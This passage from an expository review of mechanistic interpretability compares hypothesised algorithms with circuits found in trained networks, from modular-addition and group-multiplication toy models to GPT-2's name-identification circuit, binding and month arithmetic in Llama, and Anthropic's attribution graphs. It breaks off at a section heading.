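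Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that even these circuits may be partly wrong. Only components in the circuit mattered when they replaced a component's activation with its average, but components outside it also mattered when they set the activation to zero. They mention the common view that setting activations to zero is unreliable because it can put the network in a state it never normally reaches. But their training also penalises components outside the circuit only for varying between inputs, so these components can still make a constant contribution. Setting their activations to zero removes that contribution, while averaging preserves it, which would explain the different results.

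### What a benchmark can settle

InterpBench is most useful for comparing methods that search for circuits. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had found little difference between ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts to switch off. On 16 InterpBench networks, ACDC was clearly better ($p\approx0.0004$). Because the circuits in these networks are known, the comparison could show that the methods differed in accuracy and not only in which circuits they selected.

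However, the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained until every swap was perfect. That puts some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have elsewhere. A method may therefore fail because of a peculiarity of the benchmark, which weakens Gupta and colleagues' argument that a method that can't recover these circuits won't give faithful results in the largest language models. Lindner and colleagues make the safer claim that success on compiled models is "a minimum bar".

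The benchmark is a poor test of IIA in particular. Gupta and colleagues trained each network until swaps gave the predicted answers, so the correct flowchart gets a perfect score almost by definition. Only tests of a false flowchart are informative. Sutter and colleagues ran such a test on networks they had trained to follow a different flowchart, and the error was detectable with a linear mapping.

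Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, object that these benchmarks assume each task has one correct circuit. They searched GPT-2 for a subnetwork that can do the task with John and Mary when every other connection is set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first subnetwork's connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Both chose the right name every time.

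This result doesn't show that GPT-2 normally runs both subnetworks. When Chen and colleagues removed the first and left everything else on, the model was right only 46% of the time, no better than chance, even though 1,193 of the second one's connections were still in place. The second subnetwork therefore seems to work when the rest of the model is turned off, but not when it is left on. The search also had a lot of freedom to assemble something that works, because it used gradient descent to choose about 1,300 connections out of some 32,500. Still, the benchmarks don't test what a method does when several circuits could perform the task, which may be common in large models.

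Built networks also cannot show how often people's flowcharts match networks trained without a prescribed algorithm, because a researcher who compiles a flowchart into a transformer has decided in advance that the flowchart is right. Each of the 86 networks does only one small task, whereas a language model has to do many at once with shared parts.

### Comparing algorithms without describing them

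Sun and Toneva used networks built from known programs to check congruity, their score for whether two networks work in the same way. They compiled six RASP programs for sorting and counting into networks, then used Gupta and colleagues' training method to make a hundred variants of each, with different weights and architectures.

To compare two networks, they ask whether each is more like another version of itself than like its rival. Likeness here means how well a linear function can predict one network's activations from the other's, in both directions. If $q$ is the share of comparisons in which a network is at least as close to its own variant, then

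$$\text{congruity}=1-|2q-1|.$$

Congruity is therefore 1 when $q=0.5$ and 0 when $q=1$.

Networks made from the same program had high congruity. The average congruity of 0.43 among the sorting programs corresponds to picking the right variant about 79% of the time, and the 0.01 between sorting and counting programs corresponds to picking correctly over 99% of the time. The score thus distinguished individual programs and grouped them into sorting and counting families, without using those categories as input.

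Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with John and Mary, using 200 sentences and ten variants of each model. Congruity was generally high within a model family and low between families, with two exceptions. Pythia-160M resembled GPT-2 medium more than expected, and Pythia-410M resembled GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but they suggest that some heads may represent names in similar ways.

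The comparison of language models is weaker evidence than the comparison of built networks. Models within a family share training data and much of their design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differ. That explanation is less likely for the hundred variants of a program, because they had different architectures. If the method holds up, a researcher could work out a sketch in a small model and then check whether a larger one is similar enough for the sketch to apply.

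### Adding on a circle

In the networks described so far, someone put the algorithm in. Modular addition is the best-known case in which researchers had to find the algorithm a network had learned. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7.

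The obvious flowchart adds the numbers as usual and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more. The network instead turns each number into an angle. Number $a$ goes to the angle $w_ka$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets how many times the 113 numbers wind around the circle. The network stores the cosine and sine of that angle and combines those of $a$ and $b$ using the school identities

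$$\cos w_k(a+b)=\cos w_ka\cos w_kb-\sin w_ka\sin w_kb,$$
$$\sin w_k(a+b)=\sin w_ka\cos w_kb+\cos w_ka\sin w_kb.$$

It then gives every candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\sum_k\alpha_k\cos w_k(a+b-c),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on each frequency. All the cosines equal 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The wrapping comes free because adding 113 turns the angle through whole circles. For $k=1$, 100 sits at 318.6 degrees and 20 at 63.7 degrees. Together they make 382.3 degrees, which is the same direction as 22.3 degrees, where 7 sits.

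With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score $\cos(2\pi/113)$, about 0.998, against 1 for the right one. But each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so adding several together widens the right answer's lead. The network Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies. Performance fell when they removed one of these five from the output, but removing the other frequencies did no harm.

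A person is unlikely to sketch this algorithm from the task alone, because people think of 100 as a large number. The network receives 113 separate symbols, and nothing in the training data indicates which are larger, since doubling every number in the addition table (again keeping only the remainder) would leave all the sums correct. The second step of the obvious flowchart relies on knowing which numbers are larger. A mathematician who saw the task as a table of symbols might have thought of circles, which are a standard tool for such tables. Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by noticing periodic patterns in the trained weights.

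Once they had the trigonometric algorithm, it was tempting to expect it in every network that learned the task. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a variant. The "clock" networks multiply cosines and sines as above. The "pizza" networks average the two points on the circle, and the average is

$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

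The bracket gives a direction at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre, and may flip it to the opposite side. Either way, the midpoint stays on the same line through the centre, and that line is enough to identify the sum. When $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre, so this frequency contributes almost nothing and other frequencies have to compensate.

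Experiments can therefore tell a pizza network from a clock network even when both answer correctly, because the pizza network's scores depend on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are and the clock network's don't. The clock needs to multiply a quantity from one token by a quantity from another, which attention can do. When Zhong and colleagues fixed attention so that it could only average, they got pizza networks. They also found networks that ran several such procedures in parallel, so even a task this small doesn't guarantee a single mechanism.

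A coarse flowchart (turn numbers into angles, combine them, read off the answer) fits both clocks and pizzas, so whether they are different algorithms depends on how much detail the flowchart includes. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that these networks share one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, in which several pieces of partial information about a number together identify it. Even so, someone who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong still needs to know whether it multiplies or averages.

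### Combining permutations

The circle suggested a sketch for a much larger class of tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine the elements of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five cards form a group, where combining two reorderings means applying one after the other.

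Mathematicians can represent each member $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiply them, and score each candidate $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\rho(ab)\rho(c)^{-1}\bigr),$$

the sum of the diagonal entries, which is largest when $c=ab$. For rotations this is twice the cosine in the earlier formula, so the sketch includes the clock as a special case. The evidence looked good. The networks' weights contained the entries of the matrices, and their output scores closely followed the formula.

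The weak point was the multiplication, because it is not obvious how a network with one hidden layer would multiply two matrices. Such a network adds a number that depends on $a$ to a number that depends on $b$, then applies a simple function to the sum.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed a different middle step for reorderings of five or six objects, one that doesn't require multiplying matrices. In their account, neurons respond to whether a reordering belongs to a certain subset, called a coset. One coset is the set of all reorderings that move the card in position 4 to position 1. If the first reordering moves the card in position 2 to position 4, and the second moves the card in position 4 to position 1, their combination moves the card in position 2 to position 1. With five cards, this leaves 24 of the 120 possible reorderings,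 and a few more facts of the same kind leave only one.

A short calculation shows how one set of outputs can fit both accounts. Suppose a network uses cosets of this kind and scores each candidate $c$ by counting the positions $i$ at which it agrees with the true combination $ab$. With the standard representation of these reorderings by $4\times4$ matrices,

$$\#\{i:(ab)(i)=c(i)\}=1+\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\rho(ab)\rho(c)^{-1}\bigr).$$

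The right answer agrees in five positions and the closest wrong ones in three, so their traces, which are one less, are 4 and 2. Subtracting 1 from every candidate's count doesn't change the differences between them, so a network that counted agreements and never multiplied a matrix would match Chughtai and colleagues' formula perfectly at its output. A researcher has to look at the hidden layer to tell the accounts apart.

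*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu et al., 2024) found structure that both earlier accounts had missed and offered a more complete description that draws on each. Wu and colleagues then used this description to prove mathematically that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy, which is a harder test than matching activations. Checking all 14,400 pairs of reorderings also proves this without any understanding of the network, but an explanation that captures the mechanism should allow a shorter proof.

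Their explanation led to a proof that was about three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on reorderings of five objects. They couldn't obtain a useful guarantee using only the earlier explanations. For the other 55% of networks, either their explanation is incomplete or the proof method is too loose to show that it is right.

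The first and last boxes of Chughtai and colleagues' sketch were largely correct, since the matrix entries are in the weights and the traces do describe the output. Only the middle box, which described how the network solves the task, needed replacing. It had also been the most natural one to write down, because a mathematician would solve the task by multiplying the matrices.

### A circuit predicted by a proof

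A sketch can also come from a proof about what training will produce. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, studied a graph neural network, which keeps a vector for every point in a graph and repeatedly updates it from the vectors of neighbouring points. They trained it to find the shortest distance from a starting point to every other. The standard Bellman-Ford algorithm does this with the update

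$$d_v\leftarrow\min_{u}\,(d_u+w_{u,v}),$$

where $d_u$ is the best distance found so far to a neighbour $u$ and $w_{u,v}$ is the length of the connection. If a neighbour is 3 from the start and the connection is 2 long, the distance is at most 5.

Earlier work had proved that a suitably designed network must learn this algorithm if it is trained on a small set of chosen graphs to use few weights, and had predicted a circuit of 10 parameters. He and colleagues searched a network with 18,240 connections and found that circuit. On graphs of up to 200 points, the circuit alone had an error score of 0.055, slightly better than the full network's 0.058. Removing the circuit from the network raised the error to more than 21,000. This is about the strongest evidence a sketch can have, although the network was designed to resemble the algorithm.

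The full network worked on new graphs after about 1,000 rounds of training, but the 10 parameters of the minimal circuit didn't work by themselves until about round 3,000. At first the network relied on a larger circuit, which further training trimmed. A researcher who tested the minimal circuit too early would have rejected it, even though the network already gave good answers.

Networks that learn several tasks often reuse parts. In a network that He and colleagues trained on seven graph tasks, the circuits for three algorithms that all rely on the lengths of a graph's connections overlapped strongly, as textbook descriptions of the algorithms would suggest. But the network did poorly on some tasks, reaching only 36% accuracy on one.

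In a simpler network they found something the textbook wouldn't suggest. They trained it both to find shortest distances and to say whether each point can be reached at all. The usual method for the second task is breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from the start and marks every point it meets. A natural sketch would therefore have two branches, and the researchers had even supplied a separate input for the second. The network ignored that branch and computed

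$$\text{reachable}=-0.2927\times\text{distance}+2.6463,$$

answering "yes" when the result is positive, which happens when its internal value for the distance is below about 9. Unreachable points keep the very large distance they start with, so the shortcut scored 100% on the test graphs. It would presumably fail on a point that can be reached only by a long enough route.

He and colleagues discovered this by finding a circuit of 11 connections and reading its weights. Someone who began with the two-branch sketch could also have discovered it with a swap. If the branches were separate, copying only an unreachable point's distance to a reachable point should leave the answer about reachability unchanged, but in this network it would change the answer to "no".

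## Evidence from language models: sketches of single tasks

Researchers have no known algorithm against which to check a functional sketch of GPT-2 or Llama, so they can only compare rival sketches by testing which one predicts what the model does when they intervene on it. These studies usually take one narrow task that the model already does well, such as checking whether a price falls within a range or adding two numbers.

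### Checking a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tried four sketches on Alpaca, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters whose developers had trained it to follow instructions. Each prompt gave a price range and an amount, and told Alpaca to say yes only if the amount fell within the range. Alpaca got 85% of these right. (The researchers left out ranges narrower than $2.50 or wider than $7.50, because it made too many mistakes on them.)

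All four sketches always give the right answer. One has a variable for whether the amount is above the lower bound, and checks the upper bound only in the last step. Another has a separate variable for each bound. The midpoint sketch finds the middle of the range and outputs yes if the amount is no further from it than half the range's width. The remaining sketch treats the range as a single item and checks the amount against it in one step.

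Copying an internal value from one run into another can distinguish them. For example, a base prompt could give the range $3 to $8 and the amount $2, and a source prompt the range $4 to $7 and the amount $9. The correct answer to both is no, but only the source amount is above its lower bound. If Alpaca represents that fact and the researcher copies it into the base run, the model should treat $2 as above the lower bound. Since $2 is also below $8, the answer should change to yes. Copying the source's range or its midpoint should leave the answer at no.

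| Sketch | What the researchers swapped | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bound | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Whole range | The range | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The sketches that check the bounds separately matched Alpaca's own accuracy, which is about the highest that could be expected, while the others did only a little better than random directions. The sketch with one bound scored higher than the sketch with two, but Alpaca must still check the upper bound to do the task. The one-bound sketch also fits a model that checks both bounds, and it is harder to find directions for two variables at once.

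These are the best scores over all the layers and token positions tried, so they are somewhat inflated. The follow-up checks are better evidence. Directions learned with the range $5.49 to $8.49 worked just as well for the range $2.51 to $5.51 (an IIA of 0.95, against 0.94 for the original range). The IIA of the sketch with both bounds stayed at 0.83 when the researchers put unrelated text in front of the prompt, or when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". On an untrained copy of the network, the same search reached an IIA of 0.69, almost as high as the losing sketches' scores in Alpaca, but this fell to zero on every follow-up check.

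The evidence against the losing sketches is weaker than the table suggests. Wu and colleagues searched only the tokens from the first digit of the amount onwards, plus the token just before it as a control. The range comes earlier in the prompt, so if Alpaca stored the range or its midpoint there, and a later attention head read it from those tokens, the search would have missed it. The low scores suggest that Alpaca doesn't carry the range forward as a single variable, but it may still form such a variable at the earlier tokens.

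The researchers also tried 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong. The sketch with both bounds reached 0.71 on these, and its high scores were in much the same places as before. Alpaca probably ran the same checks on these prompts and narrowly missed the right output.

### Picking the right name

The task with John and Mary comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The researchers called the task indirect object identification because the missing name is the sentence's indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The researchers' sketch has three steps: find all the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

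They looked for the steps by working backwards from the output, asking at each stage which earlier heads influenced the ones they had already found. To do this, they introduced path patching. The researcher runs the model on a normal sentence, but replaces what one head contributes directly to a chosen later component with what it contributes on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for the right name drops, that connection matters.

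The chain ends with three name-mover heads, which attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. When the researchers passed names through these heads' weights, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Four S-inhibition heads (S is the repeated name) keep the name movers from attending to "John". When the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' signals, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads depend on other heads that detect the repetition by attending from the second "John" to the first, or to the word just after it.

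Wang and colleagues match three classes of heads to their three steps, but the match is loose. None of the heads they describe separately performs the first step, producing a list of names. Instead, the name movers attend directly to the earlier names, except the one that the S-inhibition heads suppress. "Dropping" a name therefore means steering attention away from it.

The sketch also contains nothing like the signal that passes between the heads. The researchers replaced the output of the detecting heads with their output on sentences where the repeated name first occurred in a different place. This reduced the model's preference for the right name at least 88% as much as replacing the S-inhibition heads' own output. Using sentences with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. The detecting heads mostly pass on where the repeated name first occurred and very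 little about which name it is, so a researcher who looked there for a variable with the value "John" would have found almost nothing.

Some heads have no counterpart in the sketch. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the right name's lead (its score minus the score of the repeated name) fell by only 5%, because other heads now did the copying. Of the eight backup heads they picked out, four had behaved much like name movers before the ablation, while others had done something different, such as copying the repeated name. Wang and colleagues guess that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

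The circuit also has two negative name movers, which lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these help the model hedge its predictions. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) follows later work by McDougall and colleagues in classifying one of them as a copy-suppression head, so its role may not be specific to names.

A flowchart of how the model normally gets its answer can be correct even though the model also contains backup components and components that work against that answer. But ablation alone would have made the name movers look unimportant, just as ablating either copy of the input in a network that stores it twice makes that copy look unimportant.

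### How much of the behaviour the name circuit explains

Wang and colleagues' full circuit has 26 heads and kept 87% of the model's lead for the right name when all the other heads were ablated. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's performance, so a good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a circuit is complete. To check for missing parts, the researchers removed the same heads from each circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The full circuit stayed close to the model when they removed heads at random or a class at a time, but the smaller one didn't. When they searched for the most damaging removals, however, they found some that made the full circuit's lead differ from the model's by 3.09, which is large compared with the model's normal lead of 3.56. The full circuit was therefore still missing something important.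 The researchers also left the MLPs intact throughout, although the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

The sketch did make a useful prediction. If both names occur twice, it gives no way to choose between them. The researchers wrote passages that mention Mary a second time ("Mary had a good day") before John hands something over, and GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and the three-step sketch is enough to suggest them. GPT-2 still preferred the right name 77% of the time when the sketch gives no answer, so it must also use some other information.

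Until recently, researchers mostly found this circuit by averaging over many sentences. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. For every head that attends from one token to another, their method looks for a small set of earlier contributions whose removal would stop that attention. It then repeats the search for the heads that made those contributions.

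GPT-2's circuits split cleanly into two groups, depending on whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. One of the name movers, the ninth head of layer 9, appears in both groups but receives very different signals in each. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and the name mover responds to that mark. When the repeated name comes second, the correct name is the first item, so the same cue would lead to the wrong name. The name mover instead relies on vaguer signals about parallel and repeated structure.

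In a Pythia model of similar size, the circuits fell into smaller groups that depended more on the wording of the sentence than on the order of the names. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the same heads did the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but their signals partly differed between languages.

The descriptions of the signals are the weakest part of this evidence. One language model wrote them and another judged them, and Franco and colleagues call the results suggestive. In their test, the descriptions were better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 but only 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The split into two groups doesn't depend on the descriptions, though.

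So a list of heads can be right for every sentence even though the account of what they do varies. Wang and colleagues' sketch has lasted partly because it is coarse enough to cover both groups. A more specific version of "find the repeated name", based only on sentences like the one about Jack and Kelly, would have failed on the other half.

### Keeping track of who has what

A model that reads that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie has to keep track of which items belong together to answer "Who loves pie?" Researchers call this binding. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied binding in a more demanding setting, using stories in which two characters each change the state of an object and may or may not see what the other does. The model has to say what one of them believes. Psychologists use a similar puzzle, the Sally-Anne test, to check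 whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief.

Their sketch centres on an operation they call a lookback. While reading, the model labels items by order of appearance and, when items belong together, stores their labels at a single token. When asked a question, the model matches the labels of the items in the question against the stored ones, retrieves the answer's label, and uses it to find the answer. The induction circuit matches stored records in a similar way. Prakash and colleagues report lookbacks in three models, with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

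Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) point out in *Mixing Mechanisms* that this work and other strong evidence for retrieval by position came from prompts with only two or three groups of items. Prakash and colleagues also asked only about the last item in a group. Experiments with seven groups had found signs of the same mechanism, but it predicted the models' behaviour poorly. Prompts with two groups have no middle group, so they could not have revealed a problem there.

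Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the positional sketch with two alternatives. In the lexical sketch, the model carries forward the item in the question and looks for the group containing it. In the reflexive sketch, it carries forward a pointer to the answer itself.

The model needs the pointer because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can store that it belongs with Tim, but "Tim" can't store anything about tea, which comes later. A model asked "Who loves tea?" therefore can't find "Tim" by searching for a token labelled "tea". It first has to get a pointer to "Tim" from somewhere else.

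To tell the sketches apart, the researchers designed pairs of prompts for which each sketch predicts a different answer. In their example, the base prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the source run into the base run.

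| Sketch | What the copy carries over | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the copy has no effect) | Nothing | tea |

With 20 groups in the prompt, a small Gemma model followed the positional sketch when the copied position was at the very beginning or end. For positions in the middle, that sketch accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the rest matched the lexical or reflexive prediction. Answers that fit none of the sketches clustered around the copied position, as if the model had located it only approximately.

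In this test, the reflexive sketch predicts the source prompt's own answer, but a swap that copied a finished answer would produce the same result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report a further experiment that confirms the pointer.

They then built a causal model that mixes all three mechanisms, with their influence depending on where the items are. Its predictions agreed 95% with the language models' probabilities for the next token. A mixture can fit more patterns than a single mechanism, so a high score is less surprising than it would be for the positional sketch alone. But when the researchers left mechanisms out, they found that an accurate model needed all three. The same mixture appeared in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Two were tested on ten tasks and the other seven on two. The causal model also worked on longer prompts with ordinary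 text between the groups.

The positional sketch was therefore correct within the range where researchers first tested it. Its failure was informative because the rival sketches had already predicted specific wrong answers. If Gur-Arieh and colleagues had tested only the positional sketch, they would have seen a low IIA in the middle of the list and had little idea what to try next.

### Adding numbers and months

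People have more ready-made sketches for arithmetic than for most tasks because schools teach procedures such as adding the last digits and carrying the one. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a single procedure of this kind. Each heuristic is a simple rule that favours some answers over others. For example, one rule might favour answers of about the right size and another those with the right last digit, and only the correct answer might satisfy both. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, cite this work, along with the studies of names and binding, as evidence that a model can use several mechanisms for what people count as one task.

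A collection of heuristics is hard to sketch as a flowchart, because a flowchart usually shows steps in order, while the heuristics are many small steps that run in parallel. A researcher could draw each heuristic as its own box, but she would have little hope of guessing which ones a model had learned.

Feucht and colleagues give the fullest picture of how this might work in one model. Their swaps had shown that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by adding ordinary numbers and converting the total to a month, not by moving round a circle. The model's mistakes were already evidence for this. It was right every time when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger and the answer wrapped round to the start of the year. If the model moved round a circle, two months after December should be no harder to work out than two months after March.

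The researchers also used swaps to find where the mistakes happen. When they copied activations from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly into plain sums, Llama output the correct total in 63% of cases. Asked which month is twenty months after October, for example, the model could reach 30 and still name the wrong month. Swaps in the other direction also worked. When the researchers copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, the model answered "February" about as often as it normally gets such questions right.

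Circles do play a part in the addition, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, not 12. The circle with period 10 encodes the last digit of the total, and the one with period 2 encodes whether it is odd or even. For four hours after 18:00, where the total is 22, the circle with period 20 narrows the total to 2, 22, 42 and so on, and circles with longer periods narrow it further. The researchers trained probes on plain sums to read these circles, then used the same directions to steer the model towards a different total in questions about months, weekdays and hours. This worked, but they had to amplify the signal tenfold, which suggests that later layers also rely on something else.

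These circles resemble the ones that small networks learn for modular addition. Researchers who expected Llama to use the same method were right about the kind of computation but not the period. The task suggests a period of 12, but Llama handles months, weekdays and hours with the same routine it uses for ordinary sums. It does even worse when asked directly for modular arithmetic, such as what 6 + 8 is modulo 12.

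After locating the addition in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons that write to the directions they had found. They identified 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Removing them cut the model's accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period. When the researchers removed just the two neurons that distinguish odd from even, the model gave less weight to the right answer and more to the numbers next to it.

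A neuron that tracks only whether a total is even resembles one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, but the 28 neurons together look more like an algorithm for addition. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different levels of detail. If so, a sketch with one box labelled "add" can be correct even though the model adds by combining many partial answers.

The analysis covers only one model, and only questions that require counting forwards. It also doesn't explain the last step of the sketch, in which Llama turns 14 into February. Nobody has yet worked out how Llama does this, even though it seems to make most of its mistakes there.

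### Which guesses survived

In most of these studies, the steps that held up were the ones the task requires, such as registering which name is repeated, or combining the starting month with the number of months to count. Researchers mostly had to replace the guesses about method. GPT-2's detecting heads pass on a position instead of a name, retrieval by position is one of three mechanisms, and Llama adds in tens. Price tagging is the exception. Alpaca could have checked the range in one step, but the guess that it checks each bound separately held up. In the sketch for combining permutations in small networks, only the guess about method failed, as in most of the other studies. The pattern makes sense, but a handful of tasks isn't much to generalise from.

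These sketches also had different origins, which affects what their success can show. Wu and colleagues seem to have written their four sketches for price tagging from the task alone. The positional sketch for binding came from earlier experiments on language models. The idea of moving round a circle of months came from probing such models and from small trained networks, and researchers already knew that language models represent numbers with periods like 2, 5 and 10. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because it has an understandable algorithm, but they worked out each head's role by tracing backwards from the output. Price tagging is thus the only case here that clearly supports drawing a sketch before looking inside the network. The others better support alternating between the two, with each partial look at the network suggesting the next sketch.

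A definite sketch was still useful when it was wrong. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could design their prompts only because they had written down what each rival explanation predicted. Feucht and colleagues copied activations into plain sums because the circle and the sum should behave differently there.

### Sketches that never appear in print

These studies don't show how often a sketch of a language model is right, because researchers seldom publish the ones that fail. Failed sketches mostly appear in print when a paper compares them with one that succeeded, as with the midpoint sketch for Alpaca. A team that tries six flowcharts on a task and finds that none of them fits has little to publish, so five published successes could be the result of five attempts or of fifty.

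Failures are also hard to interpret because, as *Interpretability at Scale* acknowledges, the search may have missed a variable, or nobody may have thought of the right sketch. This makes failures harder to publish, since a reviewer can always blame the method instead of the sketch.

The choice of tasks adds to the problem. Researchers need a behaviour to explain, so they pick tasks that the model does well, and they often narrow them further, as Wu and colleagues did with the width of the price ranges. They also prefer tasks with an obvious algorithm. Both habits favour tasks that a person's flowchart has a good chance of fitting. A flowchart for summarising a report or writing a polite refusal would probably fit less well.

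A laboratory could produce a usable figure with fairly little work. It would have to choose tasks without regard to how easy they are to sketch, write down every candidate and its predictions before the first swap, and publish all the scores.

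## Evidence from searches that start from the network

Researchers who compare sketches can only choose among the ones somebody wrote down. If Llama turns 14 into February by a method nobody has thought of, testing more sketches won't reveal it. In a bottom-up search, researchers try to avoid this limitation by first recording what is active in the model on a given input, then working out what computation the active parts perform together.

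The best-known attempt comes from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024.

### From a prompt to a graph

The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. For example, Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

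Because single neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers train a second network to imitate Claude's MLP layers with features, only a few of which are active at a time. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features there have activations

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}),$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ then adds up contributions from the features in that layer and all earlier ones:

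$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{k}.$$

Training penalises the gap between $\hat y^{\ell}$ and the real output, and also penalises using many features at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 of them active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was still about 22%.

Ameisen and colleagues swap Claude's MLPs for this imitation and call the result the replacement model. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. That isn't good enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They fix the attention weights in every head at the values Claude used, and at each layer they add the difference between the original MLP's output and the imitation's. These differences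 appear in the graph as error nodes. The corrected version gives exactly Claude's output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

With the attention weights fixed, the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is a simple product of the source's activation and a connection weight:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

As a made-up example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "say Austin" feature. The contributions to a feature add up to its value before the threshold is applied, so the researchers can work out how much each source contributed.

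Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. Software removes the nodes and connections that matter least to the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%. Hundreds often remain. A researcher then labels each feature after reading samples of text in which it is active, and groups features with similar roles. For the Dallas prompt, the groups include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

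The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene on Claude itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention, except that the researchers got the variable and its location from the graph rather than a sketch. Most people would have sketched the same two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but fewer would have included the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that the graph also contained, which operates alongside the two-step route.

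These checks provide useful but limited evidence. The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. But they typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which inflates the result, as reporting the best of many IIA scores does. Their intervention method also guarantees some of the predicted effects on nearby features, so changes in Claude's answers are better evidence. In a broader test, influence in the graph predicted fairly well how much ablating one feature would change another (a rank correlation of 0.72), but the predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

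### Adding 36 and 59

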